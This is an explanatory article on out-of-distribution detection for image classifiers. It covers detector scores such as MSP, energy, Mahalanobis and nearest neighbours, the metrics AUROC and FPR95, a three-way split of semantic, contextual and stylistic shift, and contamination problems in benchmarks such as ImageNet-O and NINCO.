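# Semantic, contextual and stylistic out-of-distribution inputs for image classifiers

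## Images outside the training distribution, and how a detector is scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "lakeside". Engineers train it by adjusting a neural network until its answers match the labels on a large collection of pictures. Once in use, the classifier receives pictures from other sources. Researchers call a picture *in-distribution* if it is of the same kind as the training pictures, and *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, if it differs from them, which can be in its object, background or style. An *OOD detector* is a function, usually added to a finished classifier, that is meant to flag OOD pictures before anyone relies on the classifier's answer.

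### Why a classifier always names a listed class

Most of the network's layers convert the pixels into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called *features*. The final layer computes one number per class, the *logit*, by multiplying the features by a set of learned weights and adding a constant. The *softmax* formula converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

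Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. These sum to one, up to rounding, whatever the image shows. Because there is no class for "none of these", one of the three classes always ranks highest. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier will label the selfie as a dish unless something rejects it.

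Even in such cases, the winning probability is often high. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential, which turns a small lead among the logits into a large lead among the probabilities.

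*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason that softmax probabilities can be high for images outside the training distribution. Softmax gives the probability of each class on the assumption that the image comes from that distribution. Suppose an image has a 0.1 chance of coming from the distribution, and a 0.09 chance of both coming from it and belonging to the top class. The top class then has a conditional probability of 0.09 divided by 0.1, or 90%, even though there is a 90% chance that the image comes from outside the distribution.

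### Two kinds of shift

Researchers define "the same kind of picture" by treating the training set as a sample from a probability distribution P(x, y) over pairs of an image x and a label y. A test image is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution. P(x, y) is the product of P(x), which describes what images occur, and P(y | x), which describes what label goes with a given image.

The literature divides departures from P(x, y) into two kinds. Under *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass that then receives a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog". Under *semantic shift*, the correct label is not among the training labels, as when a classifier of dogs and cats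 receives a picture of a fox. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, formalize this as a set of test labels that shares no members with the set of training labels.

Tamang and colleagues instead define semantic shift as a change in P(y | x), as do Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, who add that P(x) stays the same. Read literally, that describes the same kinds of images with new labels, but photographs of foxes are new images as well as examples of a new class. The definition by separate label sets fits the experiments better, including those of Wang and colleagues, who test for semantic shift with classes absent from training.

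Covariate shift includes both unusual backgrounds and unusual styles, and many test collections mix it with semantic shift. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) calls datasets with only semantic shift "near-OOD" and those that also have obvious covariate shift "far-OOD". If a detector does well on far-OOD images, we can't tell from the result which shift it responded to.

ImageNet partly solves this problem. ImageNet-21K contains photographs of some 21,000 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from the general to the specific. ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1,000 of those classes, is the usual training set for large experiments. An experimenter can train a classifier on ImageNet-1K and draw unknown objects from the remaining classes of ImageNet-21K. Because the two datasets share a collection process, their photographs are similar and covariate shift stays small.

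### Grading a detector

A detector gives each image a numerical score, accepts images that score at or above a threshold, and flags the rest. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift, but the scoring and thresholding work the same either way.

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It is the probability of the most likely class, 0.84 in the example above. A detector only needs OOD images to score lower than in-distribution images, so MSP can still work even though random noise scored 91%.

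The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD image. It depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three in-distribution images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs of an in-distribution image and an OOD image, the in-distribution image scores higher in all but one (0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is five sixths, or about 83%. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation.

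The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and this area gives the same number. The curve plots the share of in-distribution images the detector accepts (vertical axis) against the share of OOD images it accepts (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls. In the example, the detector first accepts two of the three in-distribution images, then the first OOD image, then the third in-distribution image, and finally the second OOD image. The curve therefore has height two thirds over the left half of the graph and height one over the right half. The area is one third plus one half, which is five sixths again.

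AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. A common choice is the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, which can be set without knowing what the OOD images will look like. FPR95 is the false positive rate at that threshold. Accepting an image counts as a positive, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts, and lower is better. With only three in-distribution images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD image at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.3, which gives an FPR95 of 50%.

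Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD images are, so a detector can score well on both and still raise mostly false alarms when OOD images are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 incoming images are OOD and the detector has a fairly good FPR95 of 20%. It catches eight of the ten, but it also flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 images, so roughly six in seven flags are false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

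MSP can score well by these standards even when the probabilities themselves are too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and then showed it pictures of scenes. The average top probability on the scenes was 72%, far too high for pictures that belong to none of the classes, but the AUROC was still 95%.

### Scores that read the outputs

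MSP works less well when there are many classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that many ImageNet-1K classes look alike. A classifier may spread its probability over several similar classes, which gives an ordinary picture a low MSP. They instead use the *maximum logit*, the largest class score before softmax. On CIFAR-10 the change made almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08%. For a classifier of 365 types of scene, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%.

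The *energy* score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. In the example with logits 4, 2 and 1, it is the logarithm of 64.7, or 4.17. (Strictly, energy is the negative of this number, and detectors flip the sign so that higher means more familiar.) Subtracting 3 from every logit gives 1, −1 and −2. The softmax probabilities do not change, so MSP is still 0.84, but the maximum logit drops from 4 to 1 and the energy score from 4.17 to 1.17. This is because MSP depends only on how far the top class is ahead of the others, while the other two scores also depend on how strong the evidence is overall.

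*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score and argues for keeping the overall level because it tends to be higher for in-distribution images. The paper compares two real images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number, whose MSPs are 1.0 and 0.99 but whose energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the length of the feature vector, which tends to be greater for familiar images and affects both energy and maximum logit.

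The size of the advantage depends on the measure. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six OOD datasets, Liu and colleagues report that the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. On pictures of textures, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. The energy score is still used, for example as one component of the detector in *TriScore* (2026), with a correction for classes whose logits are high on every image.

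### Scores that read the features

MSP, maximum logit and energy all use the classifier's outputs. Other detectors measure how close a new image's features, which the classifier computes before its outputs, are to those of the training images.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the *Mahalanobis distance* to measure how far a new image's features lie from the closest class average. This distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. The full method also adds a small perturbation to the image and combines distances from several layers, which improve detection considerably. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as OOD images, MSP caught 32.5% at the 95% setting, the plain distance 54.5% and the full method 96.4%. Hsu and colleagues note that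 the original method tuned its extra settings separately for each OOD dataset, which a deployed system cannot do.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that it failed. Their *nearest-neighbour* score does not make this assumption. They scale every feature vector to length one and measure the distance from the new image's vector to the k-th closest training vector, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10. A large distance marks the image as OOD.

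Sun and colleagues also compared four of these scores on a single CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives FPR95 for two of their five OOD datasets and the average over all five.

| Score | Reads | House numbers | Scenes (Places365) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | outputs | 59.7% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy | outputs | 54.4% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis | features | 9.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
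| Nearest neighbours | features | 28.0% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

Energy and Mahalanobis have nearly the same average but very different results on individual datasets. Mahalanobis mistakes fewer than 10% of house-number images for in-distribution images, but more than 80% of scenes. A detector's average over OOD datasets is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on any particular kind of image.

### Vision-language models

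The classifiers described so far learn their list of classes from labelled pictures. A *vision-language model* such as CLIP learns from pictures paired with text, and it can classify with a list that the user writes after training. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The user puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". One part of the model converts the phrases into vectors, and another converts the image into a vector of the same length. The model measures the similarity between the image and each phrase by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It then multiplies the similarities by a constant (100 for the usual CLIP models) and applies softmax.

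The constant has a large effect on the probabilities. If the similarities to three class names are 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20, softmax alone gives nearly equal probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32%. If the similarities are first multiplied by 100, the first class gets 98%.

Since the result is a set of class probabilities, MSP can be applied directly, and a widely used method called MCM does roughly this. But the model still divides all its probability among the names it is given, so another family of methods adds more names. NegLabel, for instance, adds WordNet words that are distant in meaning from the class names. An image of an unknown object can then match one of the added words, which leaves less probability for the real classes.

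The term "training distribution" fits poorly here because nobody trained CLIP on the user's list. In practice, "in-distribution" means that the image shows something on the list, but CLIP may still handle that kind of image badly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that CLIP classifies ImageNet-like photographs well and does much worse on satellite images and textures. When they used some texture classes as the known list and other textures as the unknown objects, a small conventional network trained on the known textures was a much better detector than CLIP.

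## New object, new background, new style: definitions and borderline cases

For a classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields, a photograph of a cow on a beach and a pencil drawing of a cow in a field are both covariate shift, because the right answer is still "cow". The beach photograph differs from the training images in its background, while the drawing differs in how the animal itself looks. Covariate shift can therefore be divided into *contextual shift* (a new background) and *stylistic shift* (a new style or surface texture). Together with *semantic shift* (a new object), this gives three kinds of departure from the training images.

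### Attributes that fix the label

The exact definitions use a model from Wang and colleagues, who describe a picture by its attributes, such as its colours, its textures or the shape of a bird's beak. *Semantic attributes* together determine the class label. *Covariate attributes* can vary without changing it.

In their notation, a hidden variable z stands for the underlying scene. Each attribute yⁱ comes from a distribution p(yⁱ | z) and the image x from a distribution p(x | z). The semantic attributes, Y_S, alone determine the class. Semantic shift means that p(Y_S) differs between training and testing, and covariate shift means the same for p(Y_C), the distribution of the covariate attributes. In their example, a car's vision system has learned to recognize cars by day. A bicycle has new semantic attributes, whereas a car at night differs only in covariate ones.

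These definitions describe whole collections of images, and they need two adjustments before we can apply them to a single image. One is that an image counts as semantic shift only if its semantic attributes fit none of the training classes. Suppose half of the training images show cows and half show horses, but nine tenths of the test images show horses. The distribution of Y_S has changed, but none of the test images counts as semantic shift, because every animal is still a cow or a horse.

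The pairing of object and background also matters. Suppose the training images show cows in pastures and horses on beaches, in equal numbers, and the test images show the reverse. Cows, horses, pastures and beaches are all as common as before, so neither p(Y_S) nor p(Y_C) has changed, but no training image showed either animal in its new place. A background should therefore be compared with the usual backgrounds for that class, not with the training images as a whole.

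Covariate attributes include an object's surroundings, meaning everything outside its outline, and its rendering, meaning how the object itself looks. With that split, the definitions are:

- Semantic shift: the object belongs to none of the training classes.
- Contextual shift: the object belongs to a training class, but its surroundings are unusual for that class.
- Stylistic shift: the object belongs to a training class, but its medium, style or surface texture is unusual for that class.

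A rough way to tell contextual from stylistic shift is to imagine cutting the cow out along its outline and pasting it into a photograph of an ordinary pasture. The shift was contextual if the result looks like a training image, and stylistic if the cow still looks odd, as a pencil cow would. Waterbirds, one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues use, does the reverse by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of other places, which changes only the surroundings.

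Semantic, contextual and stylistic shifts don't cover everything that can change in a picture, because some covariate attributes, such as pose, are part of neither the background nor the style. A cow lying on its back in a pasture has an unusual pose, but its background and style are ordinary.

### One classifier, eight kinds of picture

Object, background and style can each be familiar or new, which makes eight combinations. The table shows them for a cow-or-horse classifier trained on photographs of these animals in pastures. "Flag" means that the system should not answer "cow" or "horse".

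| Object | Background | Style | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | familiar | familiar | photograph of a cow in a pasture | "cow" |
| familiar | new | familiar | photograph of a cow on a beach | "cow" |
| familiar | familiar | new | pencil drawing of a horse in a pasture | "horse" |
| familiar | new | new | watercolour of a horse in a city street | "horse" |
| new | familiar | familiar | photograph of a sheep in a pasture | flag |
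| new | new | familiar | photograph of a camel in a desert | flag |
| new | familiar | new | pencil drawing of a sheep in a pasture | flag |
| new | new | new | cartoon of a penguin on ice | flag |

The correct response depends only on the object. All four pictures of a sheep, camel or penguin are examples of semantic shift, whatever their background and style, because neither label is right for them.

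A detector that responds only to the background wrongly accepts the photograph of the sheep in the pasture and wrongly flags the cow on the beach. But because it correctly accepts the cow in the pasture and flags the cartoon penguin, it would get a perfect score on a test that used only pasture cows and cartoon penguins, which amounts to a far-OOD test. Only pictures such as the pasture sheep and the beach cow can show which change a detector responds to.

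*Context is All You Need* (2026) tested a method for correcting a standard ImageNet classifier's features on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The method averages the features of six to eight pictures for each of three places: a farm, a beach and a city. Moving the cow photograph's features towards the farm average and away from the beach average helped the classifier, but moving them too far made it predict "barn". This is a single illustrative image, but it suggests that a classifier's features mix evidence about the animal with evidence about the place.

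### How other schemes divide the shifts

Most papers distinguish only two kinds of distribution shift, semantic and covariate. Others make finer distinctions, but none of the schemes compared here uses the terms "semantic", "contextual" and "stylistic" together, and this three-way division does not appear to be standard.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish four shifts, all of which leave the label unchanged. They sort them by the visual cues that survive:

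- A background shift leaves the whole object intact.
- A corruption shift, such as added noise, damages individual pixels but leaves the object's texture, shape and structure.
- A texture shift leaves shape and structure.
- A style shift leaves only structure, since an artist may redraw the outline as well as the surface.

Stylistic shift as defined above combines their texture and style shifts. Both change the object, but a classifier that relied on shape might cope with a new texture and still fail on a cartoon. In their scheme, only a background shift is confined to one part of the picture, since corruption, texture and style shifts change the background too. In a painting of a cow, the grass is also painted, so a collection of artworks does not isolate a change in how the object is rendered.

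In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) use five "nuisance factors", features that can change without changing the answer: shape, 3D pose, texture, context and weather. They searched the internet for unusual pictures of ten kinds of object and kept those with only one unusual factor. Context corresponds to contextual shift and texture to stylistic shift. Changes in shape or pose, such as the cow on its back, correspond to neither.

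Results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, suggest that shape and pose are a separate group from texture and context. The network correctly classified 76.2% of pictures with unusual textures and 78.7% of those with unusual contexts. AugMix, a method that trains the network on distorted mixtures of the original pictures, raised these figures to 82.1% and 82.6%, but slightly lowered accuracy on unusual shapes (from 73.2% to 73.0%) and unusual poses (from 73.8% to 73.3%).

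Background and texture affect a network quite differently when the background is in the picture. Their similar responses to AugMix are weak evidence against separating them, because Zhao and colleagues cropped the classification pictures to the object, which removed much of the background. They did not do this for object detection, where a network has to find objects in the whole picture as well as name them. There, unusual contexts cut a standard network's score from 72.6% to 35.6%, while unusual textures cut it only to 56.3%.

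*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) bases its categories on the inputs a deployed system might receive. Its five types are novel classes, adversarial attacks, synthetic images, corruptions and images with multiple labels. Novel classes are semantic shift. Synthetic images, which come from image generators, are loosely stylistic because the medium is new even when the picture looks like a photograph. Adversarial attacks make tiny changes to the pixels to cause an error. They don't change the label, nor do they change the background or style in any ordinary sense. The paper has no separate type for unusual backgrounds.

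| Scheme | New object | New background | New style or texture | Fits none of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | semantic | covariate | covariate | |
| Zhang and colleagues | | background | texture, style | corruption |
| Zhao and colleagues | | context | texture | shape, pose, weather |
| Guille-Escuret and colleagues | novel classes | | synthetic images | adversarial, corruptions, multiple labels |

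Blur and noise are covariate shift under any of these definitions, provided the object is still recognizable. It is clearest to call them corruptions and treat them as a separate kind of covariate shift. They are not contextual, because a blurred cow is still blurred when pasted into a sharp photograph of a pasture. Like stylistic shift, they affect the object itself, but they are not a medium or a style, and they leave the object's shape and texture largely intact. With enough noise, the object disappears and no label is correct. Guille-Escuret and colleagues apply their corruptions at the highest of five intensities because they want cases that are hard to classify correctly and where detection would be useful.

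The closest match in wording comes from medicine, but it is misleading. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, divide shifts into contextual, semantic and covariate. They call a shift "contextual" when the image comes from the wrong kind of scanner or shows the wrong part of the body, as when someone gives a CT slice to a classifier of chest X-rays, and they would reject such an image. A cow on a beach is "contextual" in the sense of an unusual background, and the classifier should still accept the image and label it a cow.

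The CT example from Hong and colleagues is difficult for these definitions. Suppose the patient has lung opacity, one of the X-ray classifier's classes. The CT slice then looks like stylistic shift, because the disease is familiar and the medium is new. A correct label exists, but the classifier has practically no chance of finding it. Hong and colleagues object that the two-way split groups this slice with a low-contrast X-ray, which the classifier might well get right. The objection is fair, because the attribute model determines which label is correct but not whether a given network can be trusted to produce it, and a decision to abstain may depend on both.

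### The task decides which attributes are semantic

The examples so far assume that the label names an object. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that which attributes are semantic depends on the task. They reason that users of an object recognizer want it to cope with a different camera or image compression, but to warn them when the object is new. A system with a different task should warn about different changes.

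Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The picture is anomalous for a scene classifier, which has to judge the combination of contents, but an object recognizer should just recognize the bed. They add that anyone who wants an object recognizer to be less certain in a new setting is in effect asking for a biased model.

That last step is convincing when the object is in plain view, but less so when the picture is dark or the object is far away. A brown shape in a pasture is more likely to be a cow than the same shape in the sea, so a classifier that ignored the background would discard useful evidence. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that an unusual background should not outweigh clear evidence from the object itself.

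For a scene classifier, the roles of object and background are reversed. If the classes are "kitchen", "beach" and "lakeside", a desert is a semantic shift because the label describes the background. A cow on the beach is an incidental detail, and the correct label is still "beach". ImageNet-1K has both object and scene classes, including many dog breeds and "lakeside", so in a photograph of a dog beside a lake, the lake is the background for the breed label but the subject for "lakeside".

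Classes defined by texture work the same way. For a classifier of "striped" and "dotted", stripes are a semantic attribute, whether they are on a shirt or a zebra. A checked shirt is a semantic shift for this classifier, but at most a stylistic shift for a clothing classifier. Style can also be the label. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) studies a classifier of monument styles, for which a building in an unlisted style belongs to a novel class. The style of the building is separate from the style of the picture, so a pencil drawing of a Gothic cathedral still counts as Gothic.

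Even when engineers know the task, a network may not learn it from the training data. Ahmed and Courville imagine a dataset with only one furry animal. A classifier can get every test picture right by checking for fur and ignoring shape. It will then mistake a new furry animal with a quite different body for the one in the training set. The new animal is a semantic shift under the intended definition, but the classifier never needed to learn body shape during training.

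A cat is a borderline case for a classifier trained to recognize dogs and vehicles. "Cat" is not one of the labels, so judged by the labels, a cat is a semantic shift. But the network may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and under that rule a cat is an unusual example of a known class. The ImageNet-OOD paper (Yang et al.) calls this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift". More experiments could show which rule the network has learned, but which rule it should have learned depends on what the user wants. The system should flag the cat if the user wants dogs, and accept it if the user wants animals.

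Yang and colleagues avoided the question in their own test set by leaving such cases out. They found the common ancestors of ImageNet-1K's classes in the WordNet hierarchy, and redefined each class as a broader category one level below an ancestor it shares with another class. In the dog-and-vehicle example, "dog" would widen to "animal" and the cat would no longer count as new. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes many new classes that closely resemble old ones, which may be the ones a user most needs to catch.

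### Pictures that fit more than one description

Some cases are borderline even though the definition is clear, because a photograph may not contain the information needed to apply it. ImageNet-1K has a class for violins but none for violas, so a viola is semantic shift. The visible difference is mainly size, however, and Yang and colleagues note that people can hardly tell the two instruments apart unless they see them side by side. "Basin" and "lakeside" are a similar pair, since many photographs would fit either label.

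Other supposedly new classes overlap with old ones, even when they come from a different dataset. "Frozen dessert" is not an ImageNet-1K class, but it includes ice cream, which is. Ahmed and Courville found a similar problem with TinyImageNet, which researchers have used as OOD data for CIFAR-10 even though both contain dogs, cats, frogs and birds.

A hybrid is a borderline case because the animal itself combines features of two classes. Ahmed and Courville say that a classifier trained only on lions and tigers should give a liger 50% for each. The liger belongs to neither class, so it is a semantic shift, and an even split is the closest available output to "neither". An even split also gives the lowest possible maximum softmax probability (MSP) for two classes, so a detector based on MSP would flag the picture.

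The definitions refer to "the object", but many pictures contain several. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class for "scuba diver" but not for "aqualung", a diver's breathing apparatus. Nearly every photograph of either shows a diver wearing an aqualung. If such a photograph is labelled "aqualung", a benchmark counts the answer "scuba diver" as a failure to detect a new object, even though it correctly describes the picture.

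An image that shows two of a classifier's known classes contains no new object, but it has no single correct label. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a dog next to a cat, shown to a classifier of dogs and cats. In a more dangerous case, a system that looks for dangerous objects receives a picture of a knife and a hat, labels it "hat" and lets it through. They collected 2,000 photographs that each show at least two of 17 ImageNet classes at a substantial size. With a ResNet-50, MSP separated these from ordinary pictures with an AUROC of 67.5%. A Mahalanobis score on the network's last layer got 38.9%, which is worse than chance. Results were nearly random on similar photographs with only one of the 17 classes, so the second object accounts for most of what the detectors detected.

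A second object in a photograph can be part of the background. For a classifier of cows and horses, a bicycle next to a cow is background. If someone adds "bicycle" to the list of classes, the same photograph has two correct labels.

Weather is harder to categorize because it can affect the surroundings, the object or both. Snow on the ground behind a cow is contextual. Fog or falling snow in front of the cow changes how the animal looks, which makes it more like a corruption, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues include snow among their corruptions. The OOD-CV results also suggest that weather affects more than the background. On pictures cropped to the object, unusual weather lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 16 points, while unusual context lowered it by only 6.5. If weather acted mainly through the background, cropping should have reduced its effect too.

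Images of new objects are often also in a new medium. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) uses "out-of-distribution" in a strictly semantic sense and tests ImageNet classifiers on two concepts that are not ImageNet classes: rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, and microscopy images. The classifiers scattered their predictions for both concepts over many unrelated labels. But microscopy is a way of making images rather than a kind of object. Both the subject and the look of a microscopy image are new to the classifiers, so either could explain the scattered predictions.

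### Grading the shifts instead of sorting them

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, conclude from such cases that the goal should be to measure how far each image has shifted, separately for semantic and covariate content, rather than to draw a sharp line. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time and no particular grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. Similarly, there may be no exact point at which an animal stops being an African elephant and becomes something new.

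The measurement uses the vectors that CLIP computes for pictures and phrases. Long and colleagues multiply each vector by a matrix and treat the first half of the resulting numbers as semantic and the second half as covariate. They train the matrix on phrases alone. When two phrases name different objects in the same style, the semantic halves should be further apart than when the phrases name the same object in different styles. The reverse should hold for the covariate halves. Because CLIP gives matching pictures and phrases similar vectors, the same matrix should also work on pictures.

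A test picture's semantic grade is based on the distance from its semantic half to the tenth-nearest semantic half among the ImageNet-1K images. Using the tenth-nearest reduces the effect of odd matches. The covariate grade is computed the same way from the covariate halves. Each scale has eight levels, so the pictures of ImageNet-21K are divided into 64 groups.

The separation works fairly well. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet-1K test images correctly using only the semantic half, compared with 70.1% using the full vector. Using only the covariate half, it classified only 7.3% correctly, but guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so that half still contains some information about the object.

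Long and colleagues then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier. For most of them, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. The exceptions were GradNorm and RankFeat, which barely improved. Covariate shift had a smaller effect. For every detector except RankFeat, pictures with more unusual renderings were harder to recognize as OOD.

ImageNet-21K has few drastic changes of style, so they also generated pictures in 51 styles, including stained glass and papercut. On these pictures, detection became easier for five of the eight detectors as covariate shift increased. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, for each step up the scale.

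| Score | Real pictures, semantic | Real pictures, covariate | Generated pictures, semantic | Generated pictures, covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |

Their explanation is that a moderate change of style makes the object harder to recognize, while an extreme one is so conspicuous that the detector responds to the style itself. The Mahalanobis score fits this explanation best, because on the generated images it changed slightly more with a step in style than with a step in object.

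The columns can be compared only roughly because the semantic and covariate scales have no common unit. The figures for MSP on real pictures therefore do not show that objects matter almost three times as much as rendering. The groups are also very uneven. There are 472,201 pictures with the least shift of both kinds, 898 with the most semantic and least covariate shift, and none with the least semantic and most covariate shift. In ImageNet-21K, strange objects tend to come in strange-looking pictures, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The generated set avoids this by having 5,000 pictures in every group.

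Neither set has a separate scale for backgrounds. The phrases for training the matrix vary the picture's style and processing but not the place, so a nameable background, such as a beach, may well count as semantic content in CLIP. Most of the 51 styles concern rendering, but "metropolis", "nautical" and "space" are likely to change the surroundings as well.

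## When the object belongs to no training class

ImageNet-1K has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals. A classifier trained on it will still give a photograph of a fur seal one of its labels, all of which are wrong. Every classifier with the same labels therefore has 0% accuracy on fur seals, so systems can differ only in how often they decline to answer.

That rate means little without the rate at which the system rejects known objects, because a system that rejected every picture would catch every fur seal. FPR95 and AUROC both account for the two rates.

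### How a new object gets a high probability

Suppose a classifier has three classes, "sea lion", "beaver" and "bagel", and a fur seal produces the logits 6, 2 and −1. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 0.4, so softmax gives "sea lion" a probability of 98%. A real sea lion might produce 9, 2 and −1, which gives 99.9%. The fur seal's probability is almost as high, despite much weaker evidence for "sea lion", because softmax compares that evidence only with the very weak evidence for a beaver or a bagel.

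The maximum softmax probability (MSP) would be low only if the fur seal resembled several classes about equally. Logits of 6, 5.8 and 5.6, for example, give a top probability of 40%.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compares two ImageNet-1K classifiers whose 95% threshold is an MSP of only 38%. At that threshold, a detector will accept a new object if the classifier gives its top class a probability of 40%, even though the other 60% is spread over other classes.

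### Near and far new classes

A new class is "near" if it closely resembles a training class and "far" if it does not. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a test set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") with 64 new classes, and their results show that some classes are much harder to detect than others. Their best detector combined the Mahalanobis score with a *vision transformer* (ViT), a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. These are some of the classes on which it did worst, with the share of pictures it wrongly accepted at the 95% setting.

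| New class | Training class it resembles | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98% |
| cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91% |
| donut | bagel | 84% |
| chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73% |
| spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69% |

Most people would also struggle with the seal and the spider, but not with the donut. A network can tell fur seals from sea lions, though. A ViT trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the same pictures "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion".

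Benchmarks use "near" and "far" a little differently, since their far sets usually add covariate shift. For ImageNet-1K, the usual near sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, whose classes were chosen by their distance from the training classes in the WordNet tree. The usual far sets are iNaturalist plants, textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection from another photo source.

A detector can also accept an image that is about as far from the training set as possible. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on plain black, white and grey images, which a covered or broken camera might produce. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network (one that scans the picture with small filters), MSP rejected all of these images, while the Mahalanobis score accepted them all.

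### Pictures chosen because a network failed on them

ImageNet-O, a test set from 2021, consists of 2,000 pictures from classes that are in ImageNet-21K but not in ImageNet-1K. The pictures were selected because a ResNet-50 classifier for 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes gave them high confidence. This selection made the test hard, as intended, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the results.

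Suppose two networks each make confident errors on 100 of the same 1,000 images of new objects, and they share 30 of those errors. Both have an error rate of 10% on the full set. If the experimenter keeps only the 100 images that fooled the first network, the first network's error rate rises to 100% and the second's to 30%. The second network now looks more than three times as good, although both had the same error rate on the full set.

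ImageNet-O is adversarial in this sense to ResNet-50 and to networks that make similar mistakes. It shows that confident errors on new objects exist, but it can't measure how common they are or provide a fair comparison between ResNet-50 and a very different network. Researchers still use it, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a valuable benchmark.

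### Known objects among the "unknown" pictures

One of the supposedly new classes in ImageNet-O is "pastry dough". As Yang and colleagues point out, ImageNet-1K already has a class for dough. The benchmark therefore penalizes a classifier for correctly answering "dough".

Bitterwolf and colleagues call this *categorical* contamination, because the definitions of the two classes overlap. They also found *incidental* contamination, where a known object happens to be in the picture. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and an image of the texture "striped" may show a zebra.

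An inspection of 400 random pictures from each of the main test sets found that many contained objects from the training classes. Excluding unclear cases, the share was 59.5% for Places (scenes), 57.0% for Species (plants, animals and fungi), 41.6% for SSB-hard and 20.2% for ImageNet-O. It was much lower for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and the iNaturalist plants (2.5%).

With this much contamination, even a perfect detector would score poorly. About 57 of every 100 Species pictures contain a known object, and a detector set to accept 95% of known objects should accept about 54 of them. Those would count as false positives, so its reported FPR95 would be about 54% even if it rejected every new object.

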